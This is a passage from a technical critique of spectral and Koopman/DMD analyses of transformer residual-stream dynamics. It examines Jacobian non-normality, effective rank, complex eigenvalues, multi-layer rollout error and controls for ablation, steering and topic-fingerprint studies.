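They warn that eigenvalues "may be precisely the wrong tool" for strongly non-normal problems, because eigenvalues determine long-run behaviour. An ordinary transformer applies each layer only once, so it has no long-run behaviour.

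### Jacobians of three language models

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of non-normality in trained transformers. It computes Jacobians, which describe how a very small change in a layer's input changes its output, rather than fitting an operator to data. Because of the skip connection, each layer's Jacobian has the form J = I + R, where R contains the derivatives of the update that the layer adds to its input.

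They analysed Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last token's state in 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text. They also analysed the randomly initialised OLMo network before training. They averaged the 1,000 Jacobians at each layer and computed the eigenvalues of the average.

One of their measures, self-alignment, is the overlap between the 64 input directions that a layer amplifies most and the 64 output directions it maps them to. The score is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions. The table gives averages over the early, middle and late layers.

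| Network | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

In Llama, the Henrici departure falls with depth from 0.91 to 0.47. Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as a change from "near-pure rotators" to nearly symmetric layers, but "rotators" is the wrong word because a pure rotation is a normal matrix, with a Henrici departure of 0. Low self-alignment also indicates non-normality, with or without rotation. A matrix that rotates a plane has a self-alignment of 1 if the plane contains its leading directions. A₁ has no complex eigenvalues, yet the self-alignment of its single leading direction is only 0.20.

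The fall in non-normality also comes mostly from the skip connection. Subtracting I from J to get the update R lowers every eigenvalue by 1 but leaves the non-normal part unchanged. The departure of R is therefore the departure of J divided by ‖R‖/‖J‖, which falls from 0.963 to 0.518 in Llama. If these end values belong to the same layers as the two departures, the departure of R falls only from 0.94 to 0.91. The update would then be about equally non-normal throughout, and late layers would look more symmetric because the identity makes up more of J. This is consistent with the self-alignment of R, which stays below about 0.20 at every layer.

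### How few directions dominate the output

Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the averaged Jacobians of all the layers to follow a small change from input to output. They summarised the product by its effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th squared singular value divided by the sum of them all. If r directions have equal gain and the rest have none, the effective rank is r.

The product has an effective rank of 6.7 for Llama and 5.9 for Gemma. Llama's last layer alone has an effective rank of about 436. Effective rank measures how strongly a few directions dominate, not how many survive, so these figures don't support their conclusion that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the output. A matrix that multiplies one direction by 10 and leaves 100 others unchanged has an effective rank of 20, even though it shrinks none of its 101 directions.

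Training causes much of the narrowing. In OLMo, the product's effective rank is about 326 before training and 42 after it, an eightfold fall. The paper describes a fall of two orders of magnitude, but that is true only if the trained product is compared with a single untrained layer, whose effective rank is 4,006. The figure of 326 may be too low because the calculation keeps at most 512 directions.

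They then tested whether non-normality causes the narrowing. Every square matrix has a Schur form, a triangular matrix obtained by rewriting it in a suitable set of perpendicular directions. The diagonal of the Schur form holds the eigenvalues, and the entries above the diagonal are the non-normal part. H is already in Schur form, and its non-normal part is the 1 in the top right corner. They multiplied the non-normal part of every layer by a factor c and recomputed the product. Setting c to 0 makes every layer normal without changing its eigenvalues.

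| Network | c = 0 | c = 1 (as trained) | c = 2 | Random non-normal part | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 216 | 16.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 | 349 | 305 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 | – | – |

Removing non-normality raises the effective rank about sixfold in all three trained models, but changing c barely affects it in the untrained OLMo. The eigenvalues alone therefore do not determine how small changes spread through these products. Llama's effective rank is still only 45 at c = 0, so something other than non-normality also narrows the product.

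The last two columns are controls. The first replaces the non-normal part with a random matrix of equal total size, and the effective rank rises instead of falling. Fernando and Guitchounts describe this control as preserving the eigenvalues, but adding a full random matrix generally changes them. Placing random entries only above the diagonal would have preserved them. The second control keeps each triangular matrix but places it in random perpendicular directions. Llama's product still narrows considerably, but OLMo's hardly does, so the narrowing in OLMo depends on the directions that training produced.

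They also repeated the procedure on R, added the identity back afterwards, and took the similar result as evidence that the skip connection is not responsible. This check is weaker than it looks because J and R have the same Schur directions and the same non-normal part, so the two procedures are identical in exact arithmetic. In Llama the rise at c = 0 was nevertheless 7.7-fold for R and 6.4-fold for J. Numerical error or the order in which the software lists the eigenvalues could explain the difference. A Schur form is not unique, and for H the other order gives a normal matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by about 0.8 instead of 0.9. Anyone repeating the experiment should try several orders.

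Growth can also be measured without eigenvalues. The length of a Jacobian's column measures how much a small change to one coordinate grows. In OLMo, coordinates whose activity was correlated with several groups of other coordinates had significantly longer columns at 24 of 32 layers after training and at none before. The effect was small, with a median of a quarter of a standard deviation, and it was reversed at 13 of Gemma's 42 layers.

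### Why nearly all the eigenvalues are complex

About 98 per cent of the eigenvalues of the averaged Jacobians come in complex pairs. Fernando and Guitchounts interpret each pair as a spiral and conclude that trained transformers route information through rotation at every depth.

However, a large random matrix has about the same share of complex eigenvalues. Edelman, Kostlan and Shub (1994) proved in *How many eigenvalues of a random matrix are real?* that, for n-by-n matrices with independent Gaussian entries, the expected number of real eigenvalues approaches √(2n/π) as n grows. For Llama's 4,096 dimensions this is about 51, which leaves 98.8 per cent complex. For Gemma's 2,560, the expected complex share is 98.4 per cent. Numerical experiments by Edelman and colleagues suggest that the entries need not be Gaussian.

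Skip connections do not change the share of complex eigenvalues, because adding the identity does not change any eigenvalue's imaginary part. But the rotation can be tiny. By the circular law, the eigenvalues of a large random matrix spread evenly over a disk. If a layer's R is random and its disk has a radius of 0.01, almost 99 per cent of the eigenvalues of J are complex, but the average angle is only a quarter of a degree per layer, or about 8 degrees over 32 layers.

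The share of eigenvalues that are complex also depends on the size of the matrix. A 10-by-10 random matrix has 2.9 real eigenvalues on average, so about 71 per cent are complex. Fernando and Guitchounts contrast their 98 per cent with the nearly real eigenvalues that Jacobs and colleagues obtained from DMD. That DMD fit had rank 10, so a lower complex share would be unsurprising even if the underlying computation were the same.

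The eigenvalues' angles are better evidence of rotation than the share of eigenvalues that are complex. The paper does not give this share for untrained OLMo, but its plots show the eigenvalues packed tightly around 1, with imaginary parts near 0. After training they spread widely. Training therefore produced larger angles, but larger updates would do this even if they were random. A fairer null model is the identity plus a random matrix as large as the trained R. At Llama's lowest ‖R‖/‖J‖, 0.518, the null model's eigenvalues fill a disk of radius 0.61 around 1, with angles of up to 37 degrees. A distribution of angles that differs from the null model's would be evidence of learned rotation.

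The same kind of null model supports the claim about non-normality. A large random matrix has a Henrici departure of about 0.71, well below the 0.94 and 0.91 calculated above for Llama's updates. The excess suggests that trained layers read from one set of directions and write to another more strongly than chance would predict.

### What averaging and isolation leave out

An averaged Jacobian can rotate states even if none of the individual Jacobians does. Suppose half the texts give a Jacobian with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and the other half give one with rows (0.5, 0) and (−2, 0.5). Both have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue. Their average has eigenvalues 0.5 ± i, which describe a rotation of 63 degrees per step with 12 per cent growth. Averaging can also hide rotation. If half the Jacobians turn a plane by 45 degrees one way and half turn it by 45 degrees the other way, the average only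 shrinks it. Fernando and Guitchounts computed singular values for each text separately, but not eigenvalues.

The second, more serious limit is that they passed the last token's state through each block without the other tokens. The token can then attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is 1. If that weight was 0.1 in the original prompt, this setup makes the token's direct path through attention ten times too strong. It also leaves out any change in the attention weights and everything the other tokens contributed, so the feed-forward network receives a different input than it did in the prompt.

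The Jacobians are therefore exact for the isolated blocks, but not for the layers as they processed the text. Their product is not the derivative of any complete run of the network. Both limitations apply equally before and after training, so the comparison still shows that training changed the blocks considerably. It is less clear how much of the narrowing would appear in a real prompt, but computing the same derivatives with the other tokens present and held fixed would answer this.

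### Four linear maps of one layer

DMD is one of several ways to replace a layer with a matrix, and the others measure different things. A one-dimensional example is the layer y = x³, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1.

| Map | What it does | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| DMD or regression | Gives the best linear prediction over all states | 0.6 |
| Exact Jacobian at x = 0.5 | Predicts the effect of a very small change at that state | 0.75 |
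| Average Jacobian | Averages those effects over all states | 1 |
| Frozen nonlinearity at x = 0.5 | Reproduces the output at that state | 0.25 |

The last row treats x³ as x² times x and holds x² fixed at 0.25. This reproduces the output exactly at x = 0.5, since 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. But if x increases to 0.6, the output rises by 0.091, while the frozen map predicts a rise of 0.025 and the exact Jacobian predicts 0.075.

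Regression and the average Jacobian agree when the inputs are Gaussian and include everything the layer uses. If x in this example were Gaussian with variance 1, both would equal 3. For a real layer, a difference between them indicates that the states are not Gaussian or that one of the calculations leaves out some of the context.

*CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses regression to fit a matrix to each layer of GPT-2 and three other models after subtracting separate means from inputs and outputs, which amounts to centred per-layer DMD. It then takes singular values instead of eigenvalues, so its results describe amplification but not rotation or long-run decay. It also records states before the network adds the skip connection, so its matrices do not map one residual-stream state to the next.

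Fernando and Guitchounts write that these regression maps explain only about 62 per cent of the output in deeper layers. That figure probably comes from GPT-2's last layer, where Fu and colleagues report an error of 38.4, apparently as a percentage of the output's length. Measured by squared length, as variance explained usually is, the map accounts for about 85 per cent.

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), Golden freezes the nonlinear parts of a whole network. For a given prompt, attention weights, normalisation factors and gates keep their values from the original run, and the resulting matrices reproduce the output almost to machine precision. Golden notes that they do so only at that exact input, not near it. The matrices can show how the input's vectors combine into the output, but not whether a disturbance would grow.

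The input and output directions of these matrices also represent different things. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading input directions correspond to words such as "bridge", and the leading output directions to possible next words such as "most". An eigenvalue describes a direction that a matrix maps to a multiple of itself, so it is a poor summary of a map from prompt words to predictions.

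The low ranks reported in these lines of work are not comparable because they are defined differently, though Fernando and Guitchounts cite them all as converging evidence that information funnels into few directions. Golden's results use stable rank, the total squared gain divided by the largest squared gain. For the earlier matrix with one gain of 10 and 100 gains of 1, stable rank is 2 while effective rank is 20. Fu and colleagues count the singular values above a threshold in single layers of GPT-2, and that count falls from 740 to 323 before rising to 756 at the last layer. All the studies find that a layer's gains differ greatly between directions, but they do not all find the same narrowing with depth.

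### What to report beside eigenvalues

An analyst who claims growth over several layers should report the singular values of the product of their operators as well as its eigenvalues, and say which directions the claim covers. Over six applications of H, states can grow by a factor of at most 2.76, the root-mean-square growth over random directions is 1.95, and states along the first coordinate shrink to 0.53 times their original length. Real states may never occupy the direction that grows most, so the analyst should also report growth for differences between actual hidden states.

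Every spectrum should be accompanied by the eigenvector condition number or Henrici departure, along with the coordinates used to calculate it. For a network with skip connections, it is more useful to report the departure for both A and A − I, because a layer with a tiny update can have a departure near 0 for A even if the update, A − I, is strongly non-normal.

A plot of the pseudospectrum shows which eigenvalues are robust enough to interpret. The useful value of ε is the size of the estimation error, which the analyst can approximate from the difference between fits to two halves of the prompts. A method that takes less computation is to add random matrices of that size to the operator and plot the eigenvalues each time. If the eigenvalues regularly cross the unit circle, the analyst can't tell from the data whether the corresponding components decay.

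The distribution of rotation angles and the total turn over the layers analyzed are more informative about rotation than the number of complex eigenvalue pairs. The analyst should compare these two measures with the same measures for a random update of equal size and for the untrained network. If the operator is an average over prompts, the analyst should also report eigenvalues for some individual prompts, which can come from Jacobians but not from single-prompt DMD fits.

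## Testing prediction across many layers and under intervention

To read an eigenvalue as growth, decay or rotation is to predict how the state changes over many layers. Kayal and Dashti test their operators one layer at a time, always starting from the true previous state. They describe one-step accuracy as the property relevant to a meaningful spectrum, but measuring it doesn't test predictions over many layers.

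### How small errors compound

Suppose a component passes through 36 layers unchanged. Fitted eigenvalues of 0.95 and 1.05 are each wrong by only 5 per cent at one layer, but over all 36 the first predicts that the component shrinks to 16 per cent of its original size and the second that it grows to 5.8 times that size. A one-step test barely distinguishes decay from growth because it applies the eigenvalue only once.

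Errors in angle also accumulate across layers. If the fitted rotation is 1 degree per layer too fast, the one-step error is 1.7 per cent of the component's length. After 36 layers the prediction is 36 degrees off, and the error is 62 per cent. *Autoregressive rollout error in latent-space reduced-order models of bluff-body wakes* (2026) attributes the long-range errors of its fluid models to this kind of phase drift. One of its comparison models is a DMD operator with every eigenvalue moved onto the unit circle to remove spurious growth and decay. This is reasonable for a wake known to repeat itself, but in a transformer it would impose the persistence the analyst wants to test.

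More generally, let r(k) be the one-step error at step k, which is the true state minus the prediction from the true previous state. When each prediction becomes the input to the next, the rollout error after n steps is

e(n) = r(n) + A r(n−1) + … + Aⁿ⁻¹ r(1).

The operator therefore acts on old errors the same way it acts on the state. Kayal and Dashti report 99 per cent of variance explained between layers 3 and 33, which corresponds to a one-step error of about 10 per cent of the state's length. The table shows how large this error could become over those 30 transitions if the states keep a constant length and the operator multiplies every error by the same factor. Errors are fractions of the state's length, so predicting zero would give an error of 1.

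| Factor per layer | Rollout error, independent one-step errors | Rollout error, one-step errors all in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 3.0 |
| 1.05 | 1.31 | 6.6 |

Models with the same one-step score can produce a usable forecast over many layers or one far worse than predicting zero. Non-normality widens this range because errors, like states, can grow transiently.

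### A network trained on single steps

The clearest evidence from a transformer comes from Jacobs and colleagues, who rebuilt the 12-layer DINOv2 from a few repeated layers. In one version, they trained three repeated layers only by teacher forcing, in which each layer receives the original network's state and learns to predict the next state. When this rebuilt network ran on its own outputs, it classified 3.9 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.5 per cent for the original and 0.1 per cent for chance.

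Jacobs and colleagues then added a loss on the states the network produced when it ran on its own predictions, and gradually phased out teacher forcing. Accuracy rose to 72.7 per cent. Training on predicted states also helped between blocks. At first they trained each block separately, starting from the original network's states. When they later joined the blocks, so that each started from the previous block's output, and trained them together, accuracy rose from 76.7 to 82.4 per cent.

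Ordinary DMD has the same objective as teacher forcing, because every column of X is a true state and the fit minimises the error in predicting the next one. The parallel is not exact. Jacobs and colleagues scored these versions with DINOv2's existing classifier, so part of the drop in accuracy to 3.9 per cent could come from a shift in the final states that a new classifier would correct. Accuracy also does not show how small the one-step error was. But the repeated unit was a full transformer layer, which can in principle learn to treat errors differently from ordinary variation, whereas a linear operator cannot do so when the two lie in the same direction.

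### The record from control

Control engineers routinely use Koopman models to predict many steps ahead. In model predictive control, a controller simulates the next several steps under different inputs, such as motor voltages, applies the first input of the best plan, and then repeats the calculation.

Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman operator theory*, warn that the errors of one-step fits can build up over many steps, and they review fits that use several steps at once. Some of these fit a separate map for each horizon. This avoids compounding errors, but it doesn't produce a single operator that can be applied repeatedly, so there is no spectrum to interpret.

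*Least-Squares Multi-Step Koopman Operator Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes an oscillator with two stable equilibria. The conventional one-step model became numerically unstable over longer horizons. When a controller used it to plan 20 steps ahead, the oscillator kept switching between the equilibria, whereas controllers based on multi-step models gradually stabilised it. The one-step model predicted especially badly near the boundary between the regions around the two equilibria, where small differences in the starting point have large effects later.

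Feedback can expose model errors that have little effect on ordinary prediction. *Control-aware Learning of Koopman Embedding Models* (2022) warns that modelling error can make the controlled system unstable, and that such error is easier to eliminate from state predictions. Suppose the true system is x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.4u, where x⁺ is the next state and u the input, and the model is x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u. If x is about 1 in the data and u about 0.1, the model's error is about 0.03, less than 3 per cent of the next state, because the input is so small. A controller designed to halve x at each step will set u = −6x, since the model then predicts 0.5x. The true result is −1.3x, so the state changes sign and grows in magnitude by 30 per cent at every step.

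*Policy-Conditioned Koopman Representations for Parameterized Closed-Loop Systems* (2026) tested 12-step predictions on six simulated systems while varying the feedback rule. A deep-learning Koopman model and kernel extended DMD exceeded the study's error threshold on all six. Extended DMD, fitted at one central feedback setting, stayed below the threshold on three, which suggests those systems changed little as the feedback varied.

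A learned operator can also be unstable even when the system is stable. *Physics-Informed Probabilistic Learning of Linear Embeddings of Non-linear Dynamics With Guaranteed Stability* (2019) reports that earlier models that ignored stability had slightly unstable modes. *Learning Stable Models for Prediction and Control* (2020) notes that predictions then diverge exponentially from the true solution. One remedy is to allow only stable matrices. The method in *Diffeomorphically Learning Stable Koopman Operators* (2021) guarantees stability no matter how inaccurate the approximation is. That guarantee is useful for control, but an analyst can't cite the eigenvalues of such a model as evidence of contraction, because the constraint forces them to be stable.

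### Steering as an input the fit never had

Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the network runs, and ablation removes a component from it. Both are inputs in the control-engineering sense, but an ordinary DMD fit uses hidden states recorded without either. *Generalizing Koopman Theory to allow for inputs and control* notes that standard DMD cannot produce a model relating inputs to outputs, and that outside forcing corrupts its modes.

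Adding a linear term Bu to the fitted model does not generally solve the problem. *Koopman form of nonlinear systems with inputs* (Iacob, Tóth and Schoukens, 2024) showed that a Koopman model can be linear in the dictionary functions while the effect of the input stays nonlinear. *SLiDE* (2026), a forecasting method that builds on this work, represents the input's effect as a map that depends on both the state and the input.

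The earlier rule F(x₁, x₂) = (0.5x₁, 0.75x₂ + x₁²) shows why. The dictionary of x₁, x₂ and x₁² describes it exactly, but the effect of a steering vector that adds 1 to x₁ just before the step depends on the state. If x₁ was 1, its square rises from 1 to 4, so the next x₂ is 3 higher than it would have been. If x₁ was −1, its square falls from 1 to 0, so the next x₂ is 1 lower. No constant B can produce both changes. The operator remains exact if the analyst recomputes x₁² from the steered state. Ordinary DMD, which lacks x₁², predicts the same change for every state.

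Steering also breaks correlations that shaped the fit. In an earlier example, a token follows y = 0.9x + u, where u comes from other tokens and tends to equal 0.2x, so the fitted eigenvalue is 1.1. If we raise x by 1 and hold the other tokens fixed, y rises by only 0.9. If all 36 layers behaved like this, the fit would predict that the push grows 31-fold, but it would shrink to 2 per cent of its size. The fit could still predict very well on ordinary text. In a real network, the push also changes the token's own attention pattern and can affect later tokens through attention, so even 0.9 would be only approximate.

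Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not intervene on their modes and so cannot establish that the model relies on them. In such an intervention, "ablating the leading mode" could mean setting its coefficient to zero or projecting out its direction, and the results can differ because modes are generally not perpendicular. For the earlier matrix H, the state (0, 1) is the sum of the modes 10·(1, 0) and (−10, 1). Setting the first mode's coefficient to zero leaves (−10, 1), which is about ten times as long as the original state. Projecting out the direction (1, 0) leaves the state unchanged, because its first coordinate is already zero. For a complex pair, the analyst has to remove both modes together, or the edited state will not be real-valued.

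### Pushes that seem to correct themselves

Jacobs and colleagues added a small vector to DINOv2's state at one layer and tracked the state's direction through the remaining layers. On average, the perturbed direction bent back towards the original one, which they interpret as self-correction.

But the states in their networks also lengthen with depth, so a disturbance of fixed size produces a smaller angle between the disturbed and undisturbed states even if the layers don't correct it. Suppose the disturbance is perpendicular to the state and a tenth as long, and the skip connection carries it unchanged while the state grows by a factor of 4.3, as in GPT-2 small. The angle falls from 5.7 to 1.3 degrees.

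Varying the layer that receives the disturbance can separate the two explanations. If the skip connection merely carries the disturbance along, one of a given absolute size has the same final effect wherever it enters. If the layers damp it, earlier disturbances have smaller final effects. Jacobs and colleagues describe the result for patch tokens inconsistently. In the main text, they write that sensitivity falls as the disturbance enters deeper, which would mean that earlier disturbances matter more. In the figure caption, they write that it falls as more layers remain, which would support damping.

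### Replacing layers with a fitted map

If replacing a layer with a fitted map doesn't harm the network's output, the map's errors evidently don't matter much. Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2024) tried this in *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory*, using multilayer perceptrons, small networks of fully connected layers without attention. One network classified points by which half of the yin-yang symbol they lie in, and the other recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They replaced a single layer in each test.

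| Network | Layer replaced | Original accuracy | Accuracy after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin-Yang | First hidden | 98.4% | 91.3% |
| Yin-Yang | Second hidden | 98.4% | 75.8% |
| Yin-Yang | Third hidden | 98.4% | 97.3% |
| MNIST | First hidden | 97.2% | 92.0% |
| MNIST | Third hidden | 97.2% | 95.8% |

These replacements are not linear functions of the layer's original input. DMD needs a trajectory, and a single layer provides only one step, so Aswani and colleagues inserted ten extra layers before the target layer and trained them to leave the target's output almost unchanged. Each extra layer is nonlinear because it includes a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. DMD with ten delays then predicted the target's output from eleven stacked states, ten of which came from the extra layers. The results show that a linear map can nearly recover the output from those eleven states,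 which is much weaker than showing that the original layer is nearly linear. An ordinary linear regression from the layer's input to its output would test that directly.

The delays also leave little repetition within each trajectory. Each input gives a trajectory of 12 states, which contains two windows of eleven states and therefore only one snapshot pair. Aswani and colleagues also plotted eigenvalues for 50 and 100 delays, but windows that long require joining the trajectories of different inputs.

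For the first MNIST layer, Aswani and colleagues found that going from one delay to ten moved the eigenvalues outwards and raised accuracy from 56.5 to 83.2 per cent with 50 inputs, and from 63.5 to 90.2 per cent with 500. Going from 50 inputs to 500 also raised accuracy, but left fewer eigenvalues on the unit circle. They therefore caution against linking better performance to eigenvalues near the circle.

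In *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics*, Aswani and Jabari (2026) use an autoencoder, which learns both the dictionary and how to map back to the original states. Their surrogate predicts how states change from the original network's input to its output, and they use it to make targeted edits that remove a class from the Yin-Yang and MNIST tasks. An edit to a surrogate is evidence about the original network only if the corresponding change to the original's hidden states has the same effect.

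Replacing several transformer layers at once would be a harder test. Kayal and Dashti describe a 2026 paper by Aswani and Jabari, *Dynamic mode decomposition along depth in vision transformers*, that replaces blocks of layers with fitted low-rank linear operators to compress the model. Success would support the replacement map, but it would support interpreting the map's eigenvalues only if the replacement for n layers were a one-layer operator applied n times. Kayal and Dashti also cite studies in which researchers deleted many layers from language models with little loss, so a linear replacement for such layers has to be compared with skipping them.

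### A procedure for transformers

The tests below all use held-out prompts. The first measures how rollout error changes with the horizon n, the number of layers predicted ahead. From several starting layers, the analyst predicts the state n layers later, for n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and more, in four ways: copying the starting state, applying the pooled operator n times, applying the n per-layer operators in sequence, and fitting one linear map between the two layers. The analyst then divides each squared error by the squared error of copying at the same horizon, because copying also gets worse as more layers update the state.

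Comparing the errors of the three predictors helps locate the problem. If the product of per-layer operators predicts well but the pooled operator does not, the layers do not share a single linear rule. If the direct map predicts well but the product does not, one-step errors are compounding. If even the direct map predicts badly, the change over those layers is nonlinear, depends on other tokens, or needs more data to fit.

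The total error can be low even when a weak mode has the wrong eigenvalue. For each mode that supports a claim, the analyst should therefore compare its actual coefficient n layers later with λⁿ times its starting coefficient, where n must be large enough for λⁿ to differ clearly from 1.

The second test replaces a group of layers with the fitted map and runs the rest of the network. The useful measure is the change in the output probabilities, because hidden-state errors of the same size can affect the output very differently. Suppose the log-odds between two possible next words equal 0.5 times the state's component along some direction. If the state has length 100, an error of length 10 leaves 99 per cent of the squared length explained. An error of this size doesn't change the odds if it is perpendicular to that direction, but along that direction it raises the log-odds by 5, which turns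 a probability of 50 per cent into 99.3 per cent.

A standard measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the next-token probabilities before and after the substitution. The analyst should report it for the fitted map, for the per-layer linear maps and for skipping the layers. If the fitted map acts on each token separately, it can't move information between tokens, so replacing the layers with it for a whole prompt also removes their attention. Replacing them only for the last token is a milder test.

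Ablation needs two kinds of random control. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction holds on average 0.05 per cent of the variance. If a mode's direction holds 10 per cent, ablating it removes about 200 times as much, so the mode will look important even if it has nothing to do with the dynamics. The equal-variance control therefore ablates random directions with the same variance as the mode's. To find one, the analyst can pick a random direction among the strong principal components and another among the weak ones, then rotate the first towards the second until the variance matches. The equal-norm control subtracts from each token's state a random vector with the same norm as the one the ablation removed. Setting the component along the ablated direction to its average instead of zero keeps the edited states closer to ordinary ones.

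The last test compares predicted and observed change. The analyst adds a small vector δ along a mode at one layer, runs the network with and without it, and records the difference n layers later. The spectrum predicts λⁿδ. A suitable score is

1 − |observed − predicted|² / |observed|²,

which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for predicting no change. The cosine between the two changes and the ratio of their lengths show separately whether the direction or the growth is wrong. The prediction that δ persists unchanged provides the baseline, and the product of the layers' Jacobians, computed with the full prompt present, gives the correct answer for very small pushes.

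Repeating the test with 2δ and −δ checks whether the response is linear. If it is, 2δ should double the change and −δ should reverse it. The range of sizes should include the one used for steering, because a prediction that holds for a push of 1 per cent of the state's length may fail at 50 per cent. Mezić and colleagues met a similar problem with a forced Duffing oscillator. Their model with the most interaction between state and input had a median error of 0.55 over ten starting points but an error of 2.98 on the worst, which lay outside the training distribution. A model with fewer interactions had a higher median error, 0.74, but its worst error was 1.05. For steering, the analyst should report the error on the worst prompts as well as the median.

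## Controls that a result must beat

A spectral measure can be reproducible, and even useful, without being evidence about dynamics, because it may respond to something simpler, such as the topic of the text or whether a network has normalisation layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that appeared to respond to human emotions. These were false positives from running many statistical tests without correction.

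A control repeats the analysis after removing what the claim depends on. If the result stays the same, the claim needs other evidence.

### Topic fingerprints and where the states lie

Kayal and Dashti represent each of 57 exam subjects by the space that its 50 strongest modes span, and compare subjects by the angles between these spaces. For 72 per cent of subjects, the nearest other subject is in the same official category, such as humanities or social sciences, compared with 24 per cent expected by chance. For 33 per cent, the nearest subject is the one with the most similar name, as measured with a separate language model, compared with 2 per cent expected by chance.

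The reproducibility test compared separate fingerprints fitted to the two halves of each subject's 100 prompts. For 97 per cent of subjects, the fingerprint from one half was closer to the same subject's fingerprint from the other half than to any of the other 56. Across seven Qwen and Llama models, this figure ranged from 93 to 100 per cent, and category matches ranged from 63 to 74 per cent.

Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare the fingerprint with static baselines, which ignore the order of the hidden states, and that such baselines might recover the same alignment. Their examples are a topic's mean hidden state and its principal subspace, the space of directions along which its states are largest.

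The algebra of DMD gives a reason to expect this. If W is invertible, all r modes together span the same space as the columns of YV. With Y = X + D, where D holds the updates, and XV = UΣ,

YV = UΣ + DV.

The columns of UΣ span the principal subspace of the input states. The updates tilt this subspace only slightly along directions where they are small compared with the states. Selecting the strongest modes could add information about the dynamics, but it did not improve the category matches.

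The distance between two topics' fingerprints does not show whether the network applies different rules to them. Suppose a network multiplies every state by 0.9 at every layer. If chemistry prompts vary only in the first two coordinates and law prompts only in the next two, their fingerprints are perpendicular, which is as far apart as they can be, even though the network applies the same rule to both. Now suppose both topics occupy the same plane, and a different network doubles the chemistry states but rotates the law states. Their two-mode fingerprints are identical, although the rules differ.

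The mean state could also match categories well. A fingerprint with only one mode matched them 44 per cent of the time, but this doesn't rule out that possibility, because the leading mode of uncentred data probably reflects what all subjects have in common. A fair test would therefore first subtract the average over all subjects.

A reproducible result need not reflect dynamics across layers, because static averages are reproducible too. Suppose each prompt's state is its subject's average plus individual variation of total variance 1, spread equally over 100 directions, and any two subjects' averages are 0.2 apart. A single prompt would usually lie closest to the wrong subject's average. But if we split each of 57 subjects' prompts into two halves of 50 and averaged each half, the averages would be much less noisy. Matching one half's average to the nearest of the 57 averages from the other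 halves would then find the right subject more than 99 per cent of the time, without using any information about layers.

Agreement across seven models has the same limitation, because all seven were given the same questions. Models with higher exam accuracy also have more category matches (rank correlation 0.79). Kayal and Dashti treat this as a hypothesis, since it is based on seven models and depends heavily on the weakest one. Better models may also separate subjects better in their static states.

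The most interesting evidence reported comes from subjects whose nearest neighbours by fingerprint differ from their nearest neighbours by name. High school geography, for example, is close to sociology and security studies in fingerprint space, but the subjects with the nearest names are high school world history, high school mathematics and high school US history. All three share the words "high school" with it, so the disagreement may come from how the subjects are named. Comparing fingerprints with embeddings of the questions themselves would better test whether the model groups subjects by computation.

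Dhor and Chen tested how well different directions predict the effects of ablation in GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names mentioned earlier. Koopman modes did better than random directions but worse than principal components, which served as a static baseline, even though the Koopman spectrum converges as the sample grows. Dhor and Chen conclude that a structure can be identifiable from data without being easy to interpret. Their criterion for deciding whether two models share a spectrum also classified two copies of Pythia-160M as different, although only their random starting weights differed. A spectrum that is reproducible within one trained model can therefore still change when the same architecture is trained again.

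### A forecast that one yes-or-no fact nearly matches

Kim and colleagues predict whether training will diverge, which they define as the loss exceeding 50 or the gradient norm exceeding 500. Their predictor is the near-unit share, the proportion of eigenvalues with modulus near 1 before training. They report an AUROC of 0.995, which is the probability that a randomly chosen run that diverged has a higher score than a randomly chosen run that did not, counting ties as half. The best baseline based on gradients or losses, the number of loss spikes in the first 500 steps, reached 0.758.

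The runs cover five ways of normalising the hidden states and one set of networks with no normalisation.

| Normalisation | Runs | Diverged | Average near-unit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 25 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Post-LN | 69 | 0 | 0.66 |
| RMSNorm | 12 | 0 | 0.16 |
| DeepNorm | 12 | 0 | 0.00 |
| SubLN | 12 | 0 | 0.13 |
| None | 84 | 81 | 0.80 |

Consider a predictor that gives every run without normalisation a score of 1 and every other run a score of 0. All 81 failed runs score 1. Of the 133 sound runs, 130 score 0 and three score 1. A failed run therefore beats 130 of the sound runs and ties with three, so

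AUROC = (130 + 3 × 0.5) / 133 = 0.989.

This result is inside Kim and colleagues' 95 per cent interval of 0.986 to 1.000, and it needs no forward pass or eigenvalues. The spectral score can improve on it only by correctly ranking the runs that lack normalisation against each other. If all of those runs scored above every normalised run, the overall figure of 0.995 would imply an AUROC of about 0.78 among them. That estimate rests on three sound runs, and an uninformative score would do at least as well about one time in 20.

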